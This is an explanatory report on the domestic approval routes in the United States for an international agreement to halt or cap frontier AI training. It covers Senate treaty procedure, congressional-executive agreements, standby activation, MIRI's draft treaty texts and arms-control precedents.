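# Approving an AI halt agreement at home: treaty routes and authorization in advance

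## What has to be approved before a country is bound by an AI halt agreement?

An AI halt agreement is an international agreement to stop or cap the training of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. None exists as of late November 2026, but researchers have published draft texts, and some members of the US Congress want the president to negotiate an agreement with China. If governments settle on a text, each must still get it approved under its own country's law. The agreement generally does not bind a country until that approval procedure is complete, and the procedure may take months or fail.

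That is awkward for a halt, which governments might want quickly after an accident or a sudden jump in capability. One possible answer is a standby agreement, which governments negotiate in advance and leave inactive until a stated condition is met. Whether legislatures can approve one early depends on what they have to approve.

### From negotiation to activation

Six steps lead from the first meeting to a working halt: negotiation, signature, domestic approval, ratification, entry into force and, for a standby agreement, activation.

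The executive negotiates the agreement. In the United States, the president's officials do the bargaining, and the Supreme Court has called the president's power to negotiate treaties exclusive, according to the Congressional Research Service report *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023). Once the negotiators settle the text, a member of the executive signs it.

Signing a treaty usually does not bind a country to it. Some agreements take effect on signature alone, if the states involved agree to that. Most modern treaties require a further act of consent, and governments often sign expressly subject to later confirmation. This is because the person signing may lack the power to commit the state. A US president who signs an Article II treaty cannot complete it without the Senate's consent, and the other countries' negotiators know this.

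Each country's constitution determines who must approve the agreement, and that approval may come with conditions. According to Mulligan, the US Senate can attach reservations, which change US obligations; understandings, which clarify the text; and declarations, which state a position. The president cannot ratify without accepting the Senate's conditions, and a reservation generally needs the other side's acceptance too. So if senators consented to a halt agreement with China but added a reservation raising the permitted size of training runs, the text would in effect go back to Beijing for acceptance.

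Ratification is the formal act by which a state declares itself bound. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents, although people often say that the Senate ratifies it. Governments exchange documents of ratification when a treaty is between two states, and each deposits its document with an agreed keeper when there are more. The agreement then enters into force on the date, or after the number of ratifications, specified in its text.

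An ordinary treaty's obligations apply once it enters into force. A standby agreement could be in force for years before its main obligations apply. They begin at activation, which requires somebody, perhaps a president or an international council, to determine that the agreement's condition has been met. If domestic law also required a new vote at that point, most of the time saved by early approval would be lost.

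### Authority to bind, power to enforce, and money

Domestic law has to provide for consent to the agreement, legal power over the companies that train the models, money, and staff.

Suppose the United States ratifies an agreement that caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps usually counted to measure how much computing went into a model). If a private laboratory in California then starts a run a hundred times larger than the cap, the United States is breaking its commitment to the other parties, whether or not any official has the power to make the laboratory stop.

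The answer depends on whether the cap is "self-executing", meaning that US courts can apply it directly, without a further statute. A non-self-executing provision binds the United States internationally but, as Mulligan explains, creates no obligation that US courts can enforce as domestic law until Congress passes implementing legislation. A clause in which each government promises to ban something looks much more like a promise to legislate than a rule addressed to companies, so the laboratory's lawyers would have a good argument that the cap is not self-executing. Unless an older statute covered the case, the laboratory could lawfully finish its run, and the State Department would have to explain the breach to Beijing.

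Congress could also cap training by ordinary law without any foreign partner. The government could then enforce the cap, but no international agreement would bind the country to keep it.

Funding, like enforcement, needs separate approval, because ratifying a treaty does not appropriate money for a monitoring agency's inspectors or for contributions to an international body. In the United States, both houses vote on statutes and spending, so a working halt needs the approval of the House of Representatives even where the Senate alone consents to the treaty.

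### What a draft halt text requires

The two fullest drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) centers on the United States and China, with other states joining later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, provides for many parties from the start.

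Both prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, so the cap would forbid training at the scale of models that companies had already released by 2025. Under the If Anyone Builds It text, each government agrees not to exceed the cap itself and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. That wording covers private laboratories but leaves each state to find the legal means of restricting them.

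The rest of the text would require a lot of legislation. Article V allows clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) only in declared facilities open to inspection. Article VIII restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips, and prohibits funding, teaching or publishing any of this research that an international agency classes as banned. Article IX requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency to penalize forbidden research, and to "enact or amend legal statutes as necessary" to make the penalties possible. Article X voids confidentiality agreements that would silence whistleblowers and obliges governments to offer whistleblowers asylum or humanitarian protection. Besides a statute to stop the training runs, the United States would have to address contract law, immigration law and probably free-speech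 doctrine. Article III also requires parties to pay assessed contributions on a scale derived from the United Nations'.

A legislature would also be approving training thresholds that can change afterwards. In the multilateral version, the agency's director-general may change them immediately where delay poses a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless a majority of a fifteen-member council approves it. The United States would have one of the fifteen votes. In the US-China version, according to MIRI's *Summary*, the council starts with two members and decides unanimously, so the United States can veto permanent changes. A senator worried about giving foreigners control over American rules would find this version far easier to accept, although it also includes the thirty-day emergency power.

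The If Anyone Builds It text has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force, and MIRI lists none among the fifteen articles of the US-China version. Yet important provisions of the published treaty text depend on when it enters into force. Governments must find and consolidate their chip clusters within 120 days "of the Treaty entering into force", and the first review conference falls three years after that date. The definition of post-training, which has its own lower cap of 10²³ FLOP, also depends on whether a model existed before the treaty entered into force. The word "ratified" appears only in the rules on amendments.

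The omission is forgivable in an illustration whose drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law" and expect governments to redo the text. It still matters because Scher and colleagues want measures prepared for "rapid adoption by key players", and a treaty's final clauses affect how quickly it can be adopted. They set how many states must ratify, whether both Washington and Beijing must be among them, and whether any obligation waits for a trigger. MIRI deals with slow politics differently, by proceeding in stages. The two governments would begin with joint statements and limited transparency, move on to secure channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits. That may be realistic, but it leaves approval of the final text until late in the process. Domestic preparation also affects the 120-day clock, since a government that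 ratified before its legislature had funded an agency would spend those days hiring.

### Three US routes, and three meanings of "in advance"

The United States can bind itself in three ways. An Article II treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. A congressional-executive agreement needs an ordinary law passed by both houses, before or after the negotiation. A sole executive agreement relies only on the president's constitutional powers and needs no vote in Congress.

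The non-binding commitment falls outside all of these. It is a political promise between governments that creates no obligation in international law. US administrations make such promises regularly. They can carry moral and political weight, but Mulligan is clear that they don't change existing legal authorities. A president could quickly promise a halt in this form, but the promise would give him no new power over the laboratory in California.

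Proposals to speed up approval tend to group together very different arrangements. One is a fast vote, in which the legislature commits to voting on a finished agreement by a deadline, without amendments, but can still reject it. The best-known example is US trade promotion authority, the set of laws that promises trade agreements this treatment. A fast vote shortens the wait, but the legislature still won't have approved the agreement when a crisis begins.

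A legislature can go further and approve a class of future agreements in advance. It passes a statute that describes the kind of deal it will accept (for instance, a verified cap on training runs that also binds China) and authorizes the president to conclude any agreement that fits, without a later vote. Because members vote before seeing the agreement's text, their control over its terms depends on how precisely the statute describes them. Opponents will argue afterwards that the actual agreement falls outside the description.

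The legislature can instead approve a fixed text and leave only activation for later. Members can read every article before voting, but they cannot know when or whether the agreement will take effect. Approval that lets a country be bound without a further vote is called pre-authorization, and this is the most informed kind. The weakness of this approach is that a fixed text can become outdated as AI training improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP activated two years after the vote would allow models as capable as those that needed about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of the vote, which would have exceeded the cap. A standby text therefore needs thresholds that someone can adjust, though each power to adjust them makes the text a little less fixed.

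### The diplomatic situation in late 2026

No approval procedure is under way, because the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have not agreed to negotiate a halt. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. At the September summit, they began a dialogue on AI risk and agreed to create a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel is for urgent communication about AI incidents, and its details were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

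The day after the Shenzhen talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it, TechRadar reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On this evidence, the agreement is at most a non-binding commitment, and it does not cover AI training.

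The pressure for something stronger comes mainly from the president's opponents in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders was already calling for a treaty in mid-September, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). On September 20 Sanders (2026) said the treaty should include "a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on super intelligence". Three days later seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to Trump before the Washington summit. The passages of their letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* concern guardrails, testing standards and verification. Enikos' *Politico*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, also quotes the letter's call for a formal agreement that would slow frontier development and possibly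 pause it on both sides.

Seventeen senators signed, all from one party, which is far short of the 67 votes an Article II treaty needs when every senator is present. Their signatures do not commit them to vote for a halt either, since they only asked Trump to consider a pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The same report says the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was pressing in those weeks for tighter limits on China's access to American chips, a demand that could be hard to reconcile with a negotiation.

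The administration opposes binding limits. Trump rejected a global AI governance body at the United Nations the day before the senators' letter. At the November summit he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026). He has since been less absolute, telling Fox News that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", so long as they do not destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, Epoch Times, 2026). That leaves room for an incident channel and perhaps for shared testing rules. It is hard to see room for a cap on training, particularly since Bessent was insisting that same week that the United States must stay ahead.

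The US president's view matters more than any senator's at this stage, because all three US routes need a president willing to negotiate, and Congress cannot negotiate for him. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but he did not propose a halt in the remarks that Veja reported. The two were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

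## How does the US Senate approve a treaty, and how long does it take?

The Senate has approved some treaties within a month of signature and left others untouched for decades. Its formal rules require only a few days of waiting, and most of the delay comes from decisions that have no deadline. The president decides when to send a treaty to the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee decides whether to take it up, the majority leader decides when the full Senate debates it, and the president decides at the end whether to ratify it.

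### From transmittal to ratification

The president first sends the signed text to the Senate, which can take years. In October 2016, governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut the use of a family of climate-warming refrigerants. It reached the Senate in November 2021, according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*.

The Senate refers each treaty to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can report the treaty to the full Senate with a favorable recommendation, an unfavorable one or none, or it can ignore the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that an ignored treaty stays before the committee from one two-year Congress to the next rather than returning to the president. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it when a Congress ends,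 the committee must report it again. A halt treaty that ran out of time on the Senate floor in December 2028 would therefore go back to the committee in January 2029, with newly elected senators in their seats and a new president about to take office.

The chair largely controls what the committee works on. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, is due to become chair in January 2027, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026).

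Once the committee reports a treaty, it goes on the Executive Calendar, the list of treaties and nominations ready for the full Senate, where it must wait a day. The majority leader can then call it up with a motion that senators may not debate, so opponents can't filibuster this step as they usually can with an ordinary bill.

The Senate first considers the treaty's text, which senators can try to amend. At least a day later, it turns to the resolution of ratification, the document in which it gives its "advice and consent". If any senator insists, a clerk must read the whole treaty aloud, including its protocols and memoranda, according to *Treaties*, a chapter of Riddick's Senate Procedure, the standard compilation of Senate precedents. For a halt agreement with long technical annexes, the reading could take many hours.

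The Senate can skip both one-day waits, the reading, and the separate stage on the text by unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objects. It commonly skips all of these for uncontroversial treaties. In September 2022, it took an extradition agreement with Croatia through every floor stage in one day.

If opponents will not agree to end debate, supporters need cloture, a vote of 60 senators that limits further debate to 30 hours. For the Kigali Amendment, senators filed the cloture motion on September 15, 2022, passed it 64–30 on September 20 and approved the amendment 69–27 the next day. Overcoming opposition on the floor therefore took about a week. Before that, the amendment had spent six months in committee and almost four more waiting for floor time.

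The Senate approves a treaty by a two-thirds vote of the senators present and voting. The president then decides whether to ratify it, and this stage can also take a long time. The United States did not join the 1948 Genocide Convention until 1989, as Sims recounts in *The Asymmetrical Nature of the U.S. Treaty Processes*. The Senate had consented in February 1986, but the government waited for Congress to make genocide a federal crime before joining. A halt treaty could be delayed at the same stage if it needed a statute to control AI companies.

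### How 34 senators can block a treaty

With 100 senators present, approval takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty. Absences lower the number of votes needed. When 97 senators voted on the New START nuclear treaty in 2010, 65 votes would have been enough. Cloture, the vote to end a filibuster, takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, so the final vote is the harder test whenever more than 90 take part. A treaty with enough votes to pass will therefore nearly always have enough to end a filibuster, which would delay approval by days rather than prevent it.

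The Senate that sits from January 2027 will have 56 members in the Democratic caucus, two of them independents, and 44 Republicans. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, calculates that a united caucus would need eleven Republicans to reach the 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto. It would need the same number to approve a treaty.

That sum assumes a treaty that Democrats want and most Republicans oppose, which this Congress is unlikely to receive. Until January 2029, Trump would have to negotiate any halt treaty and send it to the Senate. Many Republicans who would never support a Democratic president's treaty might support his. If half of the Republican senators did, he would still need 45 of the 56 Democrats and independents. Some of those would want stricter terms, and some would hesitate to give him a diplomatic success.

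The Senate cannot lower the two-thirds requirement for treaties by changing its own rules, because the requirement is in the Constitution. The incoming majority leader, Chuck Schumer, has indicated that Democrats will soon debate changes to the legislative filibuster, according to Shutt and Figueroa in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*, but those changes would not affect the treaty requirement.

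### How the Senate can reopen a text

Senators who like most of a treaty can try to change the rest by amending its text or by attaching reservations, understandings and declarations to the resolution of ratification. Each of these needs only a simple majority, according to Riddick's Senate Procedure, so 51 senators can change a treaty that takes 67 to approve. Opponents who lack the 34 votes to block a popular treaty may still find 51 for a change that a treaty partner will refuse.

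Reservations are the most obvious way for the Senate to reopen negotiations, but an understanding, which is supposed only to record how the United States reads a phrase, can do so too. For example, the Senate might adopt an understanding that the cap on "training" does not cover fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. This would change nothing if China had always read the text that way. Otherwise, the understanding would amount to a reservation, and the negotiators would have to meet again. Declarations mostly concern domestic law, such as whether US courts can apply the treaty directly, so other governments seldom have reason to object to them.

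The Senate also attaches conditions addressed to the president. According to the U.S. Senate list for 2010, the committee sent New START to the full Senate with ten conditions, three understandings and thirteen declarations. The final resolution required the president to consult the Senate in certain circumstances and to make certifications and reports. It did not change the treaty's text, so Russia had nothing to renegotiate.

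Some Republicans wanted more than that, but on December 20, 2010, Democrats defeated three amendments that they said would have killed New START by forcing new talks with Moscow (RFE/RL 2010). "Is the United States just to be a rubber stamp?" asked Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had led the Republican resistance. His complaint had some force. The Constitution gives the Senate a say in making treaties, but senators usually vote after a foreign government has signed the text, when any change would require another negotiation.

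Presidents sometimes abandon a treaty rather than renegotiate it after the Senate changes it. In March 1912 the Senate made identical amendments to arbitration treaties with Britain and France. President William Howard Taft had wanted both treaties approved as signed, and he never ratified either.

The Senate could consent to a standby agreement on condition that the president not agree to activate it without a further vote in Congress. This condition would not change the agreement's text, and no foreign government would have to accept it. But it might be the most damaging condition for a standby agreement, because a halt could not begin until Congress had voted again.

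### The treaties still waiting

The Senate probably has a backlog of a few dozen treaties. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page lists pending treaties together with approved ones and gives no total, but it does show that presidents now rarely use this route. In August 2026 the page listed one treaty for the Congress that began in January 2025, a legal-assistance agreement with the United Arab Emirates. The last action on it came six days before Trump took office, which suggests that he sent the Senate no treaties in the first year and a half of his second term.

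The treaty that has waited longest is an International Labour Organization convention on the right to organize. The last action on it was its referral to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on August 27, 1949, according to the committee's *Convention No. 87 Concerning Freedom of Association*. Human rights treaties have also faced long delays. Jimmy Carter sent four to the Senate on one day in February 1978. The United States took more than fourteen years to ratify the first of them, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and has never ratified two of the others.

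Sims attributes such delays to the number of people in the Senate who can block action, and concludes that a treaty usually needs support from both parties. Long waits aren't always caused by controversy, though. The United States signed a tax treaty with Chile in February 2010. The president sent it to the Senate in May 2012, the committee reported it in April 2022, and the full Senate approved it in June 2023.

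In an emergency, the Senate would treat a halt agreement as more urgent than a tax treaty with Chile. But a standby agreement submitted when there was no emergency would compete for committee hearings and floor time with nominations, budgets and other urgent business, and senators who disliked it could stall it by taking no action.

### Three arms-control votes

Arms control treaties are the closest comparisons, because they also commit the United States to give something up on condition that a rival does the same.

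| Treaty | Signed | Sent to the Senate | Final vote | Result | Signature to vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 5, 1963 | August 8, 1963 | September 24, 1963 | Approved 80–19 | 50 days |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 24, 1996 | September 1997 | October 13, 1999 | Rejected 48–51 | Just over 3 years |
| New START | April 8, 2010 | May 13, 2010 | December 22, 2010 | Approved 71–26 | 258 days |

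The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, shows that a quick vote can be worse than none. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held the treaty for two years and gave it no hearings of its own. Democrats kept demanding a vote, and in the autumn of 1999 the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, offered them one at about two weeks' notice, which they accepted.

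Kyl had been organizing against the treaty, as Arms Control Today later recalled, and its supporters soon found that they were far short of the votes they needed. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement. But the Senate had set the schedule by unanimous consent and could change it only by unanimous consent, which a few determined opponents refused to give. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the required 67 and is still technically pending.

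New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, and few people expected trouble when it was signed. Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START* notes that the US military leadership and almost every former Republican secretary of state and defense backed it. The committee approved it 14–4 in September, but Republicans gained six Senate seats in the midterm elections before the floor vote. On November 16, Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year, citing unresolved questions about modernizing the nuclear arsenal. One Senate staffer complained to Arms Control Today that, because of the elections, getting the treaty approved would take more concessions.

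The administration pressed on because in January the committee would have had to report New START again, to a less friendly Senate. On December 21, the seventh day of debate, supporters won cloture by 67–28, according to Isaacs and Reif. The next day, all 58 members of the Democratic caucus and 13 Republicans voted for the treaty (Congressional Digest, *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty*, 2010).

A halt treaty backed by the whole Democratic caucus in 2027 would need almost as many Republican votes as New START won. A cap on AI training seems unlikely to be an easier vote, since New START trimmed arsenals that the US and Russia had been reducing for twenty years and put no private company out of business.

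### What made 1963 fast

The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty seven weeks after it was signed. It could move quickly mainly because most of the work was already done. Fear of war and radioactive fallout also helped, as the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war less than a year earlier.

The two governments and Britain had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and senators had followed the debate. In May 1963, before the final talks began, 34 of them sponsored a resolution supporting the kind of partial ban that the negotiators later agreed on. The treaty had only five articles. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance, so it needed no inspectors on anyone's territory. It left underground testing legal, so the weapons laboratories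 could continue their work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it after President Kennedy promised them, among other things, an active program of underground tests. Because the US government carried out all American tests itself, it could comply by giving orders to its own agencies.

A halt agreement along the lines of MIRI's drafts has almost none of these advantages. It would stop the central activity of several of the country's most valuable companies and require inspections in both China and the United States. A closer equivalent of the 1963 bargain might be a ban on one narrow kind of training that both sides could monitor from outside. The Senate would probably approve such a ban faster, but it would halt much less, since all other AI development could continue.

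The Senate can still move quickly in a crisis. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO that May. Their accession protocols reached the Senate on July 11. The committee reported them on July 20, and the Senate approved them 95–1 on August 3, 23 days after they arrived. Senators agreed by unanimous consent to debate and vote on the same day. But the protocols only added two friendly democracies to a seventy-year-old alliance that senators knew well.

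Danger doesn't always persuade senators to approve a treaty, either. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and seventeen months later the Senate rejected the treaty meant to stop such tests. Supporters saw the tests as proof that the world needed a ban, while opponents concluded from them that other countries would ignore one. Senators could split the same way after an AI accident, particularly one in a Chinese laboratory. Some would want both countries to halt immediately, and others would conclude that China could not be trusted to keep to a halt.

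## Can both houses of Congress approve a halt by ordinary majority instead?

Congress can probably approve a halt agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did in 1972 for a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers. The law needs a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, so 34 senators cannot block it as they can a treaty. In practice, though, it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and it must also pass the House of Representatives, which has no vote on a treaty. Some constitutional scholars think that arms control agreements, or even all important agreements, must go to the Senate as treaties, and the courts have not settled the question.

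### How an agreement passes both houses

The president negotiates and signs the agreement, then asks Congress to approve it by passing a bill or a joint resolution, which becomes law the same way. This is called a congressional-executive agreement. Congress can also authorize such agreements before the president negotiates them. But in *Treaties' End* (2008), the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway accepts only agreements that Congress approves after negotiation as an adequate substitute for treaties.

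Opponents in the Senate can filibuster most bills of this kind, as Hathaway points out, and supporters then need 60 votes to end debate. Trade agreements under trade promotion authority are the main exception, because a statute limits debate on them.

Sixty votes are still much easier to get than 67. In the Senate that sits from January 2027, a united Democratic caucus would need four Republican votes to pass a halt this way and eleven to approve it as a treaty. If Trump negotiated a halt and every Republican senator supported it, he would need 16 votes from the Democratic caucus instead of 23. Senate Democrats also expect to debate changes to the legislative filibuster that could let a simple majority approve a congressional-executive agreement.

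The drawback of this route is that it requires a vote in the House, where a majority could reject an agreement that 67 senators supported. That matters less for a halt than for an agreement such as an extradition treaty, because even a halt treaty would depend on the House for enforcement powers and money.

The statute that approves the agreement can also provide for its enforcement by prohibiting companies from exceeding the training cap, setting the penalties and creating an inspection agency. Hathaway counts this as one of the route's advantages, since congressional-executive agreements rarely need separate implementing legislation. A single law would avoid the kind of delay that held up the Genocide Convention after the Senate had consented. But a bill that covered everything in the MIRI drafts would interest many congressional committees, and each might want to rewrite its own part.

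### Legal force, and how hard it is to leave

Either route gives other governments the same binding promise. Within the United States, a congressional-executive agreement has "the force and effect of an act of Congress", according to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1996), which advises the executive branch on law. Mulligan explains that a self-executing treaty has the same rank as a federal statute and so overrides state law. But a treaty provision may turn out not to be self-executing, while Congress can write the law approving an agreement so that courts can apply it from the first day.

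Neither route protects a halt from a later Congress. If Congress passed a new law allowing larger training runs, American courts would apply that law, however the United States had joined the agreement. The United States would still be bound to China under international law and would be in breach of the agreement.

The two routes may differ more in the president's power to withdraw. The executive branch has long claimed that a president can end a treaty on his own under its terms, and the Supreme Court declined to rule on the claim in 1979. Hathaway argues that Congress can impose stricter rules on withdrawal when it approves an agreement by statute. If she is right, China might have reason to prefer a congressional-executive agreement, because the next American president would find it harder to leave.

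### How often the United States uses each route

Hathaway counted 375 treaties and 2,744 congressional-executive agreements from the last two decades of the twentieth century, or about seven agreements for every treaty. The ratio varied widely by subject.

| Subject, 1980–2000 | Article II treaties | Congressional-executive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 375 | 2,744 |
| Arms control | 15 | None found |
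| Taxation | 73 | None found |
| Investment | 43 | 77 |
| Trade and commerce | 27 | 226 |
| Atomic energy | 1 | 117 |
| Defense | None listed | 358 |

The total probably overstates how often Congress approved agreements by statute, because it includes 782 miscellaneous agreements for which Hathaway did not trace any authorizing law. Without them, the ratio falls to about five to one.

More importantly for a halt, most of the agreements relied on broad laws that Congress had passed well before the negotiations. The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 alone authorized agreements in categories that together account for more than 800 of them. Hathaway found only a small number that Congress had approved after seeing the text. She lists nine laws approving such agreements, one of them from 2006, and warns that the list is incomplete. The agreements include the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)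 and a nuclear cooperation agreement, but none that limited American weapons.

The 358 defense agreements are not really precedents either, because they covered matters such as training, logistics and the legal status of American troops abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Related Issues Concerning International Security Agreements* similarly distinguishes these fairly routine arrangements from major commitments, such as a promise to defend another country, which presidents have traditionally sent to the Senate as treaties.

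The State Department makes the first choice of route for each agreement. Its guidelines list eight factors, including the risks to the nation as a whole, the need for speed and whether Congress would have to pass further laws. Hathaway thinks only two of them, past practice and the preference of Congress, help much in choosing between a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement. Past practice would favor a treaty for a halt if officials classed it as arms control, and a statute if they classed it as regulation of trade and industry. The Senate may want to protect its treaty power, and Hathaway notes that a majority of senators can defeat a joint resolution if they feel the president is bypassing them. So a president who chose this route for a halt would be wise to get Senate leaders to agree first.

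### Does the Constitution allow the substitution?

The Constitution sets out the procedure for treaties but does not mention congressional-executive agreements. Scholars have argued since at least the 1940s about whether such agreements can replace treaties.

In *Treaties and Congressional-Executive or Presidential Agreements* (1945), Myres McDougal and Asher Lans made the classic case for full interchangeability. They argued that the two-thirds rule lets a minority in the less representative house frustrate the majority of the country. They also thought that the framers' reasons for leaving out the House no longer applied. The framers had expected the Senate to help negotiate treaties in detail, and they considered the House too large to keep secrets. At the Constitutional Convention, a motion to replace the two-thirds rule with approval by a majority of all senators failed by only six states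 to five.

McDougal and Lans added that a president could turn to both houses once it was clear that a Senate minority would block a treaty. A halt treaty with 62 supporters in the Senate could therefore come back as a joint resolution and pass, if the House agreed. The defeated senators would call this a trick, and some of the 62 might agree.

Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defended interchangeability on a different basis in 1995. In Hathaway's account, they accepted that the idea did not go back to the founding, but argued that Congress, the president, the courts and legal scholars had together created a new constitutional understanding in the late 1930s and early 1940s. The new method was well established by the time both houses approved the Bretton Woods agreement on the postwar economic order in 1945.

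Hathaway wants presidents to use congressional-executive agreements for nearly everything, but her figures suggest that the two routes are not yet interchangeable in practice. Agreements on some subjects go almost entirely by one route, and agreements on others almost entirely by the other. She finds no convincing principle behind the division and attributes it to history, particularly the 1950s fight over human rights treaties, which some senators feared would undermine racial segregation.

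Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, attacked Ackerman and Golove's argument the same year they published it. He thinks that important international agreements have to go through the Senate as treaties, because the Constitution provides that procedure and no other. Tribe denies that Congress can invent a second method just because the text does not call treaties the "only" one. He also warned that making the two methods fully interchangeable would let Congress conclude agreements by itself, although the Constitution gives the president the leading role in negotiating them. On his view, NAFTA and American membership of the World Trade Organization both needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a halt agreement surely would too.

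John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, took a middle position in 2001. He argued that Congress must approve an agreement by statute if it regulates something within Congress's ordinary legislative powers, such as commerce. If the agreement goes beyond those powers, or covers a subject on which the president and Congress have competing powers, it must be a treaty. He found that this roughly matched practice, with trade agreements approved by statute and arms control agreements made as treaties.

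Yoo's test would probably divide the MIRI drafts in two. A cap on training by private companies regulates commerce, so it would need a statute. But the drafts also restrict the government's own training runs, including those of the armed forces, which the president commands and Congress funds and regulates. Those restrictions look like a subject for a treaty. If Yoo is right, the president might have to win 67 votes in the Senate for the limits on government training and a majority in both houses for the limits on companies.

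Tribe's reading of the text is the simplest, but it is unlikely to prevail because too much practice has accumulated against it. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Supreme Court in 1892 and 1928 rejected the argument that congressional-executive agreements invade the Senate's treaty power. The doubt about arms control is harder to dismiss. Louis Henkin, a leading authority, considered the two routes generally interchangeable, but he cautioned that using a congressional-executive agreement for a major alliance or disarmament arrangement might raise doubts.

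### What the NAFTA case left open

A federal appeals court had the chance to decide the question in *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001). The foundation and several labor unions argued that NAFTA was void because the Senate had never approved it by a two-thirds vote. The Senate had passed the law approving NAFTA by 61 votes to 38, too few for a treaty.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the case dismissed. It held that whether NAFTA needed approval as a treaty was a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress, so it did not rule that NAFTA was constitutional. It limited its holding to international commercial agreements such as NAFTA, which leaves out arms control agreements. In a footnote that Hathaway cites, the court called Yoo's approach, which would require courts to judge matters outside their usual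 expertise, "unhelpful" for that reason.

If a laboratory challenged a halt, the government would argue that the choice of route was again a political question. It could also argue that Congress can cap training by American companies with or without an international agreement. If a court accepted the second argument, the cap would survive even if the agreement did not. The greater legal risk would be to the American promise to China and to any limits on the government itself.

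### The five-year missile freeze of 1972

The nearest precedent for a halt by this route is the Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972, along with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The ABM Treaty limited defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze part of the offensive forces.

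The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. A protocol limited the United States to 710 missile launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union to 950. Both could continue to modernize their missiles. Each would check the other's compliance from outside, mostly by satellite. The agreement lasted five years, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

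Nixon's secretary of state advised him to send the ABM Treaty to the Senate alone and the Interim Agreement to both houses. In his letter of June 10 (State Department, 1972), he explained that the Interim Agreement was limited in scope and time, and would apply only until the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty. The same reasoning could support sending a temporary AI halt to both houses, but not one meant to be permanent.

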